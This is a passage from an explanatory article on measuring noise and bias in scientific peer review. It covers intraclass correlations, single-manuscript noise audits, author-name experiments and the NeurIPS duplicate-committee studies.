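| Differences between papers | 2.50 | 2.89 |
| Reviewers (level noise²) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Remainder (pattern noise²) | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| System noise² | 1.33 | 2.00 |

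By coincidence, 1.33 is the system noise in one column and the pattern noise in the other, which shows how easily someone comparing two audits could match up the wrong figures. The 2.00 can be checked quickly by squaring the difference between the scores of every pair of reviewers on every paper. The average of these squares is 4, and the variance is always half of this average.

Which column to use depends on whom the audit is about. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* makes this distinction and treats the type of rater as fixed, meaning that the study already includes every type of interest. A prize committee with three permanent members is fixed in this sense. A conference's reviewers are nearly always a sample, and three reviewers are a very poor one. With so few, the estimated variance for severity can even be negative,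 which a real variance can't be, and researchers usually report it as zero.

Brennan (2025) notes in *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module first published in 1992, that the remainder also includes every source of error the study did not identify. In the example, it covers lasting differences in taste, mood on the day, and scores entered in the wrong box. All of it is conventionally called pattern noise, but an auditor shouldn't treat it as a measure of how far reviewers differ in what they value.

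### The intraclass correlation

Studies of peer review rarely report noise in points. They usually report an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the papers. For a single reviewer in the example, it is

ICC = 2.89 ÷ (2.89 + 0.67 + 1.33) = 0.59

so 59% of the variance in individual scores comes from differences between papers and 41% is noise. An ICC of 1 would mean no noise, and an ICC of 0 would mean that the scores did not distinguish between the papers at all.

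Researchers use several versions of the ICC, which can give considerably different values for the same data. The ICC of 0.59 includes differences in severity as error. If the same three reviewers score every paper and the conference only wants a ranking, A's generosity raises every paper's score equally and doesn't affect the order. We can then leave the 0.67 out of the formula, which raises the ICC to 0.68. Brennan calls the version that counts severity the index of dependability and the version that leaves it out the generalizability coefficient. Another version is for studies in which every paper has different reviewers, and it gives 0.57 if we treat the twelve scores as coming from twelve people.

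For an ordinary journal or conference, 0.68 overstates reliability, because authors do not all get the same reviewers. If a study reports an ICC without saying which version it used, a reader can't tell whether the figure counts differences in severity between reviewers.

The ICC also depends on how much the papers differ. If the four papers had been more alike, with a component of 0.5 instead of 2.89, the same noise would have produced an ICC of 0.20. Because of this effect, called range restriction, a low ICC is weak evidence that reviewers are unusually noisy unless the study also reports the noise in points. For decisions such as accept or reject, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement between two judges for chance.

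### Averaging several reviewers

Journals and conferences rarely rely on one reviewer. Averaging the scores of three reviewers divides the noise variance by three, from 2.00 to 0.67, and leaves the variance between papers at 2.89. The ICC of the average is therefore 2.89 ÷ (2.89 + 0.67) = 0.81.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result directly from the ICC of one reviewer. If *r* is that ICC and *k* is the number of reviewers, then

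ICC of the average = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.59 and *k* = 3, this is 1.77 ÷ 2.18 = 0.81. Each further reviewer adds less than the one before, so raising the figure from 0.81 to 0.90 would take seven reviewers in all.

The reliability of a single real reviewer is probably lower. Arbuzov uses an illustrative value of 0.34, taken from a pooled analysis of journal reviewing, and gets 0.61 for three reviewers and 0.67 for four. At that level, a journal would need eight reviewers to reach 0.8. Few editors could find eight willing specialists for every manuscript, so they can use the formula to find out early that a target is unrealistic.

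A reader may see a figure of 0.81 without being told that it applies to an average. It measures how well the panel as a whole distinguishes between papers, and it can look respectable even when individual reviewers disagree a good deal. Reporting it with the single-reviewer figure of 0.59 and the number of reviewers keeps readers from mistaking it for the reliability of one reviewer.

The formula assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, and this is a strong assumption. Reviewers who talk before scoring, or who learned the same prejudices in the same graduate programme, tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *ρ*, Arbuzov's formula for the variance of their average error is

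variance for one judge × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *k*)

With *ρ* = 0, this is the variance for one judge divided by *k*, as before. With *ρ* above zero, the part they share never averages away, however many judges there are. Arbuzov gives the example of twelve evaluators whose leanings have a correlation of 0.9. For removing those leanings, the twelve are worth about 1.1 independent evaluators. (He calls these leanings "bias". His use of the word covers everything lasting in a judge, including level noise and stable pattern noise, and he keeps "noise" for occasion noise alone.)

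An auditor can't detect shared errors from the ICC, because they raise it. Suppose 1.00 of the 2.89 variance between papers comes from a fashion that all the reviewers follow and that is unrelated to quality. The scores and the ICC of 0.81 would be the same, but only 1.89 of the average score's variance of 3.56, or 53%, would reflect quality. Adding more reviewers who follow the same fashion could never raise this share above 65%. If reviewers conferred before scoring, the ICC for one reviewer would rise, and an editor who put it into the Spearman–Brown formula would get an even more misleading figure for the panel.

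When a judgement has several sources of error, adding judges may also be less effective than reducing another source. In Brennan's invented example of a writing test, each person answers several essay questions and several raters mark the answers. With three questions and two raters, the typical error is 0.35 points. Calculated from his variance components, the error falls to 0.31 if the number of raters doubles and to 0.27 if the number of questions doubles, because people's results depend more on the question than on the rater. Arbuzov describes a similar result from a real case, in which 54 candidates went through nine short interviews. Eva and colleagues calculated that adding interviews would improve consistency more than adding interviewers to each one. A funder that wants to judge researchers rather than single proposals might similarly learn more from a second piece of work than from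 another opinion on the first.

### What each design can separate

The calculations above were possible because every reviewer scored every paper. In most existing peer review data, each reviewer scored only some of the papers, and which scores are missing determines which kinds of noise an auditor can identify.

| Design | What the auditor can calculate | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
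| One paper, many reviewers | System noise for that paper | Level noise and pattern noise |
| Many papers, different reviewers for each | System noise | Level noise and pattern noise |
| Many papers, the same reviewers, one score each | Level noise and pattern noise | Stable pattern noise and occasion noise |
| Many papers, the same reviewers, two separate scores each | Level, stable pattern and occasion noise | True quality and errors that all reviewers share |

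Paper 1 alone would not show that A's high score came half from generosity and half from taste. Adding more papers doesn't help if each has its own reviewers. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* analyses a case like this, in which a different supervisor rated each student teacher. The analysis has a component for raters within each person rated, but none for severity alone, because the severity of two supervisors can't be compared if they never rated the same student. A journal that sends every manuscript to new specialists has the same problem. Conferences have somewhat less of it, because each reviewer reads several papers and shares some of them with other reviewers.

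To estimate occasion noise, suppose A, B and C score all four papers again months later, without remembering their first scores. Six of the twelve scores stay the same, three rise by a point and three fall by a point. The squared changes average 0.5, and half of this, 0.25, estimates occasion noise². The remainder in the sample estimates was 1.33, so stable pattern noise² would be about 1.08. In this invented case, the reviewers' lasting tastes would add far more noise than their changing moods.

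The wait between the two scores affects how much occasion noise an audit detects. Arbuzov reanalyses an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which 428 people guessed the same quantities twice. When the second guess came immediately, averaging a person's two guesses was as accurate as averaging the guesses of 1.11 different people. When it came three weeks later, the average was as accurate as that of 1.32 people. Arbuzov calculates from this that occasion noise made up at least 20% of the variance in a person's own error for the immediate guesses and at least 49% after three weeks. Both figures are minimums because people partly remember or repeat their first answer. Guessing is a much simpler task than reviewing, so the percentages probably don't apply to peer review, but an audit that asks for the second score too soon will very likely understate occasion noise too.

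Even the fullest of these designs can't reveal an error that all the reviewers share, however many reviewers there are. If A and B both overrate a paper by two points, the error cancels when the auditor subtracts one score from the other. To find the shared error, the auditor needs a reference standard to use in place of the correct score. Arbuzov recommends testing judges repeatedly on cases with known answers. The repeats separate occasion noise from lasting errors, and the answers show how much of the lasting error the judges share. His examples are AI models that grade other models' work, for which such cases are easy to find. He has not yet estimated a shared error for any real panel.

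## Sending one manuscript to many reviewers

The most direct way to run a noise audit at a journal is to send one manuscript to many more reviewers than usual and compare their reports. In *A noise audit of the peer review of a scientific article*, Bonavia and Marin-Garcia (2023) did this at Working Papers on Operations Management (WPOM), which Marin-Garcia edits. They believed no journal had audited its own noise before. Researchers had already sent single manuscripts to many reviewers, but for other purposes, such as checking whether reviewers noticed planted errors.

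At the start of 2022, the two researchers chose the last manuscript that WPOM had accepted but not yet published, a plan for a systematic literature review. Two reviewers had assessed it without knowing who wrote it, and Marin-Garcia had accepted it before anyone suggested an audit to him. With the authors' consent, he invited 24 more reviewers, using the journal's standard email and its usual four-week deadline. The invited reviewers did not know about the audit or the earlier acceptance. Eighteen agreed and sent a review.

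Two reviewers recommended rejection, three recommended major changes, ten recommended minor changes, and three recommended accepting the paper as it stood. WPOM tells its reviewers that a paper needing major changes will go through another round of review, but one needing minor changes will not. So thirteen of the eighteen (72%) were ready to see the paper published with at most a check by the editor.

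### What two reviewers would have decided

WPOM normally uses two reviewers, so Bonavia and Marin-Garcia worked out what would have happened to the paper with two drawn at random from the eighteen. The journal publishes a paper when both reviewers recommend acceptance or minor changes, and normally rejects it when both recommend rejection. If both recommend major changes, or one recommends major changes and the other rejection, the paper goes to a new round, after which the journal will probably reject it. If only one reviewer recommends acceptance or minor changes, the outcome is undecided.

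They calculated the probabilities by multiplying the shares of the recommendations. The chance of two favourable reviewers, for example, is 13/18 × 13/18, or about 52%. They describe the results as applying to the 153 different pairs that eighteen people can form, but the multiplication also allows the same reviewer to be drawn twice, which always produces agreement. Counting the 153 pairs directly gives slightly different figures.

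| Outcome | Published figure | Distinct pairs | Share of the 153 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 52.1% | 78 | 51.0% |
| Undecided | 40.1% | 65 | 42.5% |
| Hard to publish | 6.5% | 9 | 5.9% |
| Reject | 1.2% | 1 | 0.7% |

The correction is small here because only one draw in eighteen picks the same reviewer twice. In an audit with six reviewers, it would be one in six, and the published method would noticeably understate the disagreement. Counting only distinct pairs also gives a better estimate for the journal's whole pool of reviewers, since an editor never asks the same person for both reports.

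Bonavia and Marin-Garcia suggest that the half of the pairs that would not have led to publication could be considered noise. But noise is disagreement between reviewers, and in ten of those 75 pairs both reviewers agreed that the paper was not ready. If all eighteen had asked for major changes, every pair would have counted as noise even though the reviewers all agreed. The 42.5% of pairs in which one reviewer was favourable and the other was not is a much better measure. For comparison, reviewers who picked one of the four recommendations at random would split this way half the time.

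The 42.5% depends heavily on the boundary between minor and major changes, which Bonavia and Marin-Garcia suspect is unclear despite the journal's definitions. If the three reviewers who asked for major changes wanted only what others would call minor ones, 120 of the 153 pairs, or 78%, would have led to publication. The sample is also small. Even if the eighteen were a random sample of WPOM's reviewers, the true share of favourable reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly nine tenths, so the chance of two favourable reports could be from about a quarter to three quarters.

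### Where the reviewers agreed

The reviewers also filled in a checklist of fourteen items, saying whether the paper dealt with each one sufficiently, marginally or not at all. These are the items with the most and least agreement, leaving out one on manual searches, which ten reviewers marked as not applicable or left blank.

| Item | Sufficient | Marginal | Not at all | Not applicable or no answer |
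|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full electronic search strategy | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic search strategy | 17 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Criteria for including studies | 17 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sources of information | 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| How the search was evaluated | 10 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Why a new study is needed | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Period covered, with reasons | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Additional search methods | 5 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

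The reviewers agreed about things they could check by finding a passage in the paper, such as the search strategy. They disagreed about whether the authors had made a good enough case for the study, a question that takes more judgement.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the checklist. Bonavia and Marin-Garcia blame unclear wording for the disagreement on four items, the same four that some reviewers marked as not applicable or left blank. They don't mention the item on the period covered, but it is obviously flawed because it asks for both a period and the reasons for choosing it. One reviewer noted that the period was 2012 to 2020, while another complained that the authors had not justified it. Both could be right, and a reviewer who found a period but no reasons might fairly have ticked either "sufficient" or "marginal".

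The written comments also need careful reading, because some only seem to contradict each other. One reviewer praised the paper for following the usual structure of such articles and another said that it did not, which is a real contradiction. But when one reviewer called the variables appropriate and another said that the authors had not defined them, they were commenting on different things. Bonavia and Marin-Garcia chose the comments for contrast, so the comments show that authors can receive contradictory advice, but not how often they do.

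The lowest marks for clarity to non-experts, definition of variables and rationale of the study each came from a different reviewer, so the low marks did not all come from one severe reviewer.

### What the WPOM audit leaves open

With only one manuscript, the auditors could not separate level noise from pattern noise, as they acknowledge.

Marin-Garcia chose the 24 reviewers from among the journal's most active and punctual. They probably know its standards better than occasional reviewers do, so the audit may understate the disagreement among all its reviewers. The choice of paper could also have lowered the measured disagreement. Bonavia and Marin-Garcia expected less noise because the paper had already been reviewed and revised. But reviewers might have agreed even more about a hopeless manuscript, and the audit included no rejected paper for comparison.

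The auditors also treat the editor's acceptance as the right answer when they count how many of the eighteen reviewers agreed with it. This is a poor standard, because the decision might easily have gone the other way. The editor accepted the manuscript after reports from two reviewers, and by the audit's figures only about half of all pairs of reviewers would have supported acceptance. The comparison isn't exact, because the first two reviewers saw an earlier version.

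### Changing the author's name

If a famous author's name makes all the reviewers think better of a paper, an audit like WPOM's can't detect the shared error. To measure the effect of the name, a researcher has to show different names to different reviewers and choose at random who sees which.

For *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent many reviewers the same paper on speculation in asset markets, which had been submitted to the Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance. Two members of the research team had written it together: Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, who was at the start of his career and had 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so the reviewers' opinion of the institution could not explain a difference. Nobody had posted or presented the paper before, so reviewers could not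 find the missing names by searching for the title.

The analysis covers 3,299 invited researchers, all recently published in finance journals, of whom 534 sent in a report. The clearest comparison uses the 313 whose invitation named no author, so they agreed to review the paper without knowing who wrote it. When they opened the manuscript, some saw Inoua as the corresponding author, some saw Smith, and some saw no name.

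| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major changes | Minor changes | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |

The rejection rate was almost three times as high under Inoua's name as under Smith's. Chance differences between the groups are very unlikely to explain this gap. The researchers assigned the names by institution so colleagues who discussed the paper would not discover they had seen different versions. Smith's name also raised ratings on all six of the publisher's standard questions, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate.

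Reviewers within each group also disagreed with each other. To compare that disagreement with the differences between group averages, we can number the recommendations from 1 for reject to 4 for accept. The average was 1.47 under Inoua's name, 1.77 with no name and 2.57 under Smith's, so replacing Inoua's name with Smith's raised the average by 1.1 steps. A typical recommendation differed from its group's average by 0.73 steps under Inoua's name, 0.85 with no name and 1.05 under Smith's.

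Differences between the three groups account for 21% of the variance in the 313 recommendations. The other 79% is disagreement between reviewers who saw the same version of the manuscript. This split assumes that the steps between recommendations are equal. It also depends on the two names used, which differed extremely in fame. With two authors of more similar standing, the 21% would probably have been smaller.

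By the pair count used in the WPOM audit, 50% of reviewer pairs disagreed about whether to reject the finance manuscript when it carried no name, as often as two coin tosses differ. At WPOM, 21% of pairs disagreed on the same question. The difference doesn't mean that finance reviewers are noisier, because disagreement over a yes-or-no question is greatest when opinion divides evenly. About half the reviewers wanted to reject the finance paper, which was a new submission, while WPOM's manuscript had already been accepted.

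For the same reason, we can't tell from the experiment whether a famous name makes reviewers more or less consistent. On the four-step scale, the spread was widest under Smith's name and narrowest under Inoua's, where two thirds of the reviewers chose the lowest option and could not go lower. But on the simpler question of whether to reject, pairs of reviewers disagreed more often under Inoua's name (46%) than under Smith's (35%). The name moved reviewers towards one end of the scale or the other, which changes any measure of spread.

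The experiment also doesn't show which group was right. Huber and colleagues use the reviewers who saw no name as the baseline and conclude that Smith's name helped the paper and Inoua's hurt it. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, points out that reviewers can't observe a paper's true quality and may reasonably treat the author's reputation as a clue to it. On that view, the reviewers who saw no name lacked useful information. But Smith and Inoua both wrote the paper, so the reviewers who saw either name had accurate information, and the two groups still came to very different conclusions about the same text.

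The whole effect of the names would look like noise to someone who analysed the 313 reports without knowing about the names, but it would be bias in an ordinary review where everyone sees the same name.

### Who agrees to review

Huber and colleagues also named the author in some invitations. Of the researchers who replied, 39% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 29% when it named Inoua, and 31% when it named nobody.

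Reviewers who agreed to review the paper after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation recommended rejection in 52% of cases, compared with 65% for those who saw his name only on the manuscript. The 52% rate is close enough to the 48% for the anonymous paper that the difference could easily be chance. So the experiment does not show that a little-known author would do better at a journal that hides authors' names than at one that puts them in the invitation. Smith still had a large advantage, with a rejection rate of 19% when the invitation named him.

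Ordinary noise audits face the same problem. At WPOM, six of the 24 invited reviewers did not take part, and three or four more unfavourable reports would have changed the results considerably. In the finance experiment, only about one in six invited researchers sent a report.

Unlike WPOM's reviewers, those in the finance experiment knew they were in a study, because privacy law and university ethics rules required their consent. The researchers did not tell them what the study was testing. When asked for consent, about a fifth of those who had accepted the invitation refused or did not respond. Knowing about the study may have made the others more careful, which would affect all the groups but might still change the size of the gap. Huber and colleagues also note that Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith light-skinned, so racial prejudice may account for part of what they call status bias.

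The experiment's main weakness is that it used only one paper, as WPOM's audit did. Boudreau describes the name's effect in this experiment as extreme compared with results elsewhere. Huber and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Okike and colleagues, in which 119 reviewers assessed an invented submission listing two prominent researchers as authors. Reviewers who could see the names were more likely to recommend acceptance. Fame therefore seems to affect reviews of papers other than Smith's, although the size of the effect may be peculiar to Smith's paper.

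A researcher can cover more papers by using fewer reviewers for each. In a trial that Boudreau reviews, McNutt and colleagues sent each of 127 medical manuscripts to two reviewers and randomly chose which one would see the authors' names. Reviewers who did not see the names gave lower marks for methods, but the two groups' final recommendations did not differ. This design measures the average effect of hiding names across 127 papers instead of one.

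### Published papers under invented names

In *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, Peters and Ceci (1982) took twelve articles by researchers from prestigious American psychology departments, each from a different journal. They replaced the authors and their departments with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. The journals let reviewers see authors' names. Because the study had no comparison group, it can't show whether a journal's changed decision was due to noise or to prestige.

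Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed, which removed three of the papers. The journals rejected eight of the remaining nine, often for what the reviewers called serious methodological flaws. Sixteen of the 18 reviewers recommended against publication.

The rejections could have happened by chance, even if the famous names had not helped the papers get published the first time. These journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions, so if they had chosen entirely by lot, the chance of at least eight rejections among nine papers would still have been 44%. The study selected papers that had succeeded once, and if luck had played a part in that success, many would fail on a second attempt under any name. *Reviewer reliability: Confusing random error with systematic error or bias* (Presser, 1982), a commentary published alongside the study, raised this objection.

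Only two of the 18 new reviewers were favourable, so at most two of the nine papers can have received split reports. This agreement isn't enough to show that something had turned the reviewers against the papers as a group, because reviewers who recommend rejecting most of what they read will also agree most of the time.

Even if chance was not the cause, something other than prestige could have been. Boudreau notes that after several years the articles may have looked less original and their references out of date. The new reviewers may have been stricter than the original ones, and some may have suspected a resubmission and recommended rejection without saying why. The invented institutions also did not resemble ordinary, less prestigious universities, so reviewers may have reacted to their oddness. In the finance experiment, by contrast, reviewers from the same pool read a new paper over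 the same period, and its two authors were real people at one university.

Boudreau writes that Peters and Ceci planned a second half to their study, in which they would resubmit rejected papers under the names of well-known authors at prestigious institutions. They had to cut it short after editors discovered what they were doing and their institutions intervened. If decisions were a lottery, journals would have accepted about 20% of these papers too. A much higher acceptance rate would have been strong evidence of prestige bias, since papers that had already been rejected are unlikely to be better than the average submission.

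## Having two committees judge the same submissions

Peters and Ceci had to deceive journals to get a second decision on the same article, but the organisers of a conference or funding programme can arrange one themselves. They draw a random sample of submissions and form two committees with no members in common. Both committees take every sampled submission through the whole process, each with its own reviewers, discussion and senior member who recommends a decision. The organisers then count how often the two decisions match.

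Having two committees judge the same submissions measures noise in the final decision, which comparing individual reviewers can't do. Reviewers' scores are noisy, but the decision also depends on what happens after scoring. Averaging removes some of the noise. Discussion may remove more, or it may spread one reviewer's mistake to the others, and the senior member may overrule everybody. A second committee repeats all of these steps. In the largest experiment of this kind, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers on which each was unanimous, so comparing reviewers within either committee would have shown no disagreement.

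The design has a price, which is that it says little about how much of the noise is level, pattern or occasion noise.

### Fresh reviews for old grant proposals

Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published an early, partial version of the design in 1981. According to Boudreau, critics in the US Congress had been calling peer review at the National Science Foundation (NSF) an "old boy" system, and the National Academy of Sciences wanted evidence. The NSF supplied 150 proposals it had recently decided on, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, and half of them had received funding. New reviewers rated the proposals by the same criteria, without discussing them.

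The new ratings reversed the NSF's decision in 25% of cases. Cole, Cole and Simon concluded that whether a proposal got funding depended roughly half on the proposal and the applicant, and half on the "luck of the reviewer draw". Science News reported this in 1981 under the headline *Luck Is 50% of the Peer Review Process*. The estimate of half makes sense because, when half the proposals get funding, tossing a coin for each would reverse 50% of the decisions, and 25% is halfway between that and perfect agreement.

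Nobody in the NSF study made a second funding decision. Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, explains that the researchers ranked the 50 proposals in each field by their original average rating and again by their new one. They counted a reversal whenever a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. For the original decisions, NSF staff also read the reviewers' comments and, in economics, consulted a panel. The study repeated neither step. In solid-state physics, the average ratings accounted for only about 70% of the variation in the NSF's decisions, so a proposal that changed places in the ranking might have kept its grant.

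Harnad also objects, correctly, that the reversals add no information to the correlations between the two sets of average ratings, which ranged from 0.60 to 0.66. If ratings follow a bell curve, correlations of that size imply that 27% to 30% of proposals will be in the top half of one committee's ranking and the bottom half of the other's, which is close to what happened. The same data can be described as a "moderately high correlation" or as "half luck", and news coverage used the second description.

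The number of new reviewers is also uncertain. Boudreau puts it at about a dozen per proposal, while Harnad infers about four from the published tables. The variances Harnad quotes fit four, since the variance given for an average rating is a quarter of the variance for a single reviewer. If there were a dozen, their average would be much steadier than an ordinary NSF review, and the study would have understated the disagreement between two ordinary reviews.

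### NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has twice had two committees judge the same submissions. The 2014 programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, describe the first experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They split the reviewers into two committees at random, but assigned the area chairs, who lead the discussion of each paper, by hand so that both committees covered every subject. Both committees finished reviewing 166 of the papers.

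By 2021 the conference had grown to 9,122 submissions. That year's chairs report their experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They again duplicated a random tenth of the papers, but formed a separate pair of committees for each one instead of dividing everyone into two fixed halves. Their analysis covers the 882 duplicated papers that were still under consideration when authors received the first reviews.

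| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew after the first reviews | not counted | 118 |
| Total | 166 | 882 |

The disagreement rate is the share of all these papers that one committee accepted and the other rejected. It was 43 ÷ 166 = 25.9% in 2014 and 203 ÷ 882 = 23.0% in 2021.

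To judge these figures, we need to know how often committees would disagree if they chose papers at random. Suppose each accepts a share *p* of the papers. The chance that committee A accepts a paper and committee B rejects it is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance of the reverse is the same, so

random disagreement rate = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

In 2014 the committees accepted about a quarter of the papers. If they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the submissions. In 2021 they accepted 206 and 195 papers, or 22.7% on average, so the random rate would have been 35.1%. In both years the real committees disagreed about two thirds as often as random ones would have.

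The flip rate is the share of papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected. In 2021 the two committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, and 203 of these 401 acceptances were for papers that the other committee had rejected, a flip rate of 50.6%. In 2014 the flip rate was 49.4% (43 of 87).

So the same 203 papers make up 23% of the submissions and half of the acceptances. The disagreement rate is lower because its denominator includes the hundreds of papers that neither committee wanted. In general,

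flip rate = disagreement rate ÷ (2 × acceptance rate)

and for 2021 this is 0.230 ÷ (2 × 0.227) = 0.506. Under random acceptance the flip rate would be 1 − *p*, or 77.3%, so the real figure is again about two thirds of the random one. Neither measure makes the committees look better or worse *compared with chance*. By both, the 2021 committees did 35% better than random, and this 35% is practically the same thing as a Cohen's kappa of 0.35.

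The relevant figure depends on who is asking. The 23% is relevant to someone about to submit a paper who wants to know how likely another committee would be to decide differently. The 50% is relevant to a hiring committee looking at an accepted paper. For an author whose paper has just been rejected, the relevant figure is the chance that the other committee would have accepted it, which was 14.9% in 2021 and 17.5% in 2014.

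People reacted very differently to the two measures. Before the 2014 results came out, Cortes had predicted a disagreement rate of 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median guess on a public forecasting site was around 30%. The actual rate of 25.9% was within that range and should not have been a surprise. The uproar was about the news that half of the accepted papers would have been different under a different committee.

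The flip rate can also mislead when people compare venues with different acceptance rates. Half of the NSF's 150 proposals had been funded, so that study's reversal rate of 25% is also its flip rate, which is half the rate at NeurIPS. But the correlation between the two NeurIPS committees' average scores was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021, only slightly below the NSF's 0.60 to 0.66. Most of the gap in flip rates arises because NeurIPS accepted less than a quarter of its papers.

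### What discussion adds

Members of a committee agree more after discussion. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that in 2025 at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 in the first reviews to 0.33 in the final scores. With only one committee, nobody can tell whether the reviewers learned something about the paper or merely gave in to each other.

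Comparing two committees is a way to check whether discussion uncovers real strengths and faults. If it does, the committees' scores should move closer together even though the committees never spoke to each other. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between their average scores barely rose, from 0.575 before the authors' replies and the discussion to 0.586 afterwards.

A smaller experiment had a more encouraging result. In 2018 the computer scientist Hannah Bast had two committees of 12 people each judge all 51 submissions to one track of the European Symposium on Algorithms (ESA). In *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, published in Communications of the ACM, she compared how the committees ranked the papers that were at least considered for acceptance, on a scale where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones. Agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.63 after reviewers discussed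 each paper, then fell to 0.58 after the final round, in which the committees compared the remaining borderline papers and voted. Bast had constantly reminded members to answer each other and update their scores. The chairs of a conference with thousands of reviewers can hardly do that, so the NeurIPS result is probably the better guide for large conferences.

### Choices behind the numbers

The 118 withdrawn papers count as agreement in the 2021 disagreement rate. Withdrawing a paper removed both copies, so neither committee made a decision on it. Counting these papers as agreement assumes that both committees would have rejected them. That is mostly reasonable, since authors were most likely to withdraw when both sets of reviews were poor. If the committees had split on one in ten of these papers, the disagreement rate would have been 24.4% instead of 23.0%.

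Excluding the withdrawn papers raises the disagreement rate to 203 ÷ 764 = 26.6%, the figure Huang (2026) uses in *The Review Lottery* for papers that reached a decision. The random rate also rises, to 38.7%, so the committees' advantage over chance shrinks from 35% to 31%. The flip rate stays at 50.6% because neither committee had accepted any of the withdrawn papers.

The 23.0% is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 25.9% from 2014. The 26.6%, like the 25.9%, leaves out papers that dropped out, but only four of the 170 papers dropped out in 2014, against 13% in 2021. Many of the weak papers that authors withdrew in 2021 would have stayed in the 2014 experiment and been rejected by both committees.

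Beygelzimer and colleagues correctly conclude that there is no evidence that the process became noisier as the conference grew, but the 2014 sample was too small to settle the question. Huang's 95% interval for that year's disagreement rate runs from 19.2% to 32.6%, so the true rate could have risen or fallen by several points undetected.

The 2014 flip rate is even less certain. It is based on the 43 papers one committee accepted and the 44 the other accepted, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that it could be between 36% and 62%. The same kind of calculation for 2021 gives roughly 45% to 57%. The rates for the two years are within about a point of each other partly by luck.

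The 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if borderline decisions count as agreement. NeurIPS accepts most papers as posters and a few as spotlights or orals, whose authors give a talk. Area chairs could note that a decision might move up or down a level. For the 16.0% figure, a rejection and a poster acceptance count as agreement if the acceptance was marked as one that might move down or the rejection as one that might move up.

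The 16.0% figure is useful for understanding the disagreement, but it is not a better estimate of the noise, because each excused paper was still accepted by one committee and rejected by the other. It also can't be compared with the random rate of 35.1%, because random committees would mark some of their decisions as borderline too, and the same rule would then excuse some of their disagreements. A few of the marks were also out of date, because some area chairs forgot to change them when papers changed category late in the process. This left nine rejected papers labelled as candidates for moving down.

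After the decisions, the chairs showed the area chairs and their seniors the other committee's reviews, asked for their opinion, and received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by their own committee, and in only 7% did they think the other committee had been right. Going by the marks that the area chairs made at the time of the decision, only about 30% of the split decisions were borderline. The difference may be because the people who answered had easier cases, or because it is more comfortable to call a paper borderline once you know that colleagues disagreed with you. In some cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compares the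 two committees' reviews criticism by criticism.

The results of these experiments are easy to misquote because some writers report the flip rate and others report its complement, the share of accepted papers that the other committee also accepted. The flip rate was 49.4% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021, while the complement was 50.6% in 2014 and 49.4% in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence also use the term "accept precision" for the complement in their main text and for the flip rate in an appendix.

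Some accounts give a higher flip rate for 2014. Bast, for example, writes that the committees' lists overlapped by 43%, which means a flip rate of 57%. Cortes and Lawrence explain that early commentators did not have the full table and used the whole conference's acceptance rate, which was lower than that of the duplicated papers. Dividing the 25.9% disagreement rate by twice the target acceptance rate of 23% gives 56% instead of 49%.

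### Why agreement is worst at the top

A conference that accepts fewer papers will usually have a lower disagreement rate, because both committees reject nearly everything, but its flip rate will be higher. Beygelzimer and colleagues used the area chairs' marks to work out what would have happened if NeurIPS had accepted fewer or more papers in 2021. The random rates below follow from the formulas above.

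| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Disagreement rate (random) | Flip rate (random) | Better than random by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% (5.9%) | 88.9% (96.9%) | 8% |
| All except borderline posters | 16.0% | 20.3% (26.9%) | 63.2% (84.0%) | 25% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% (35.1%) | 50.6% (77.3%) | 35% |
| Borderline rejections as well | 34.4% | 29.4% (45.1%) | 42.7% (65.6%) | 35% |

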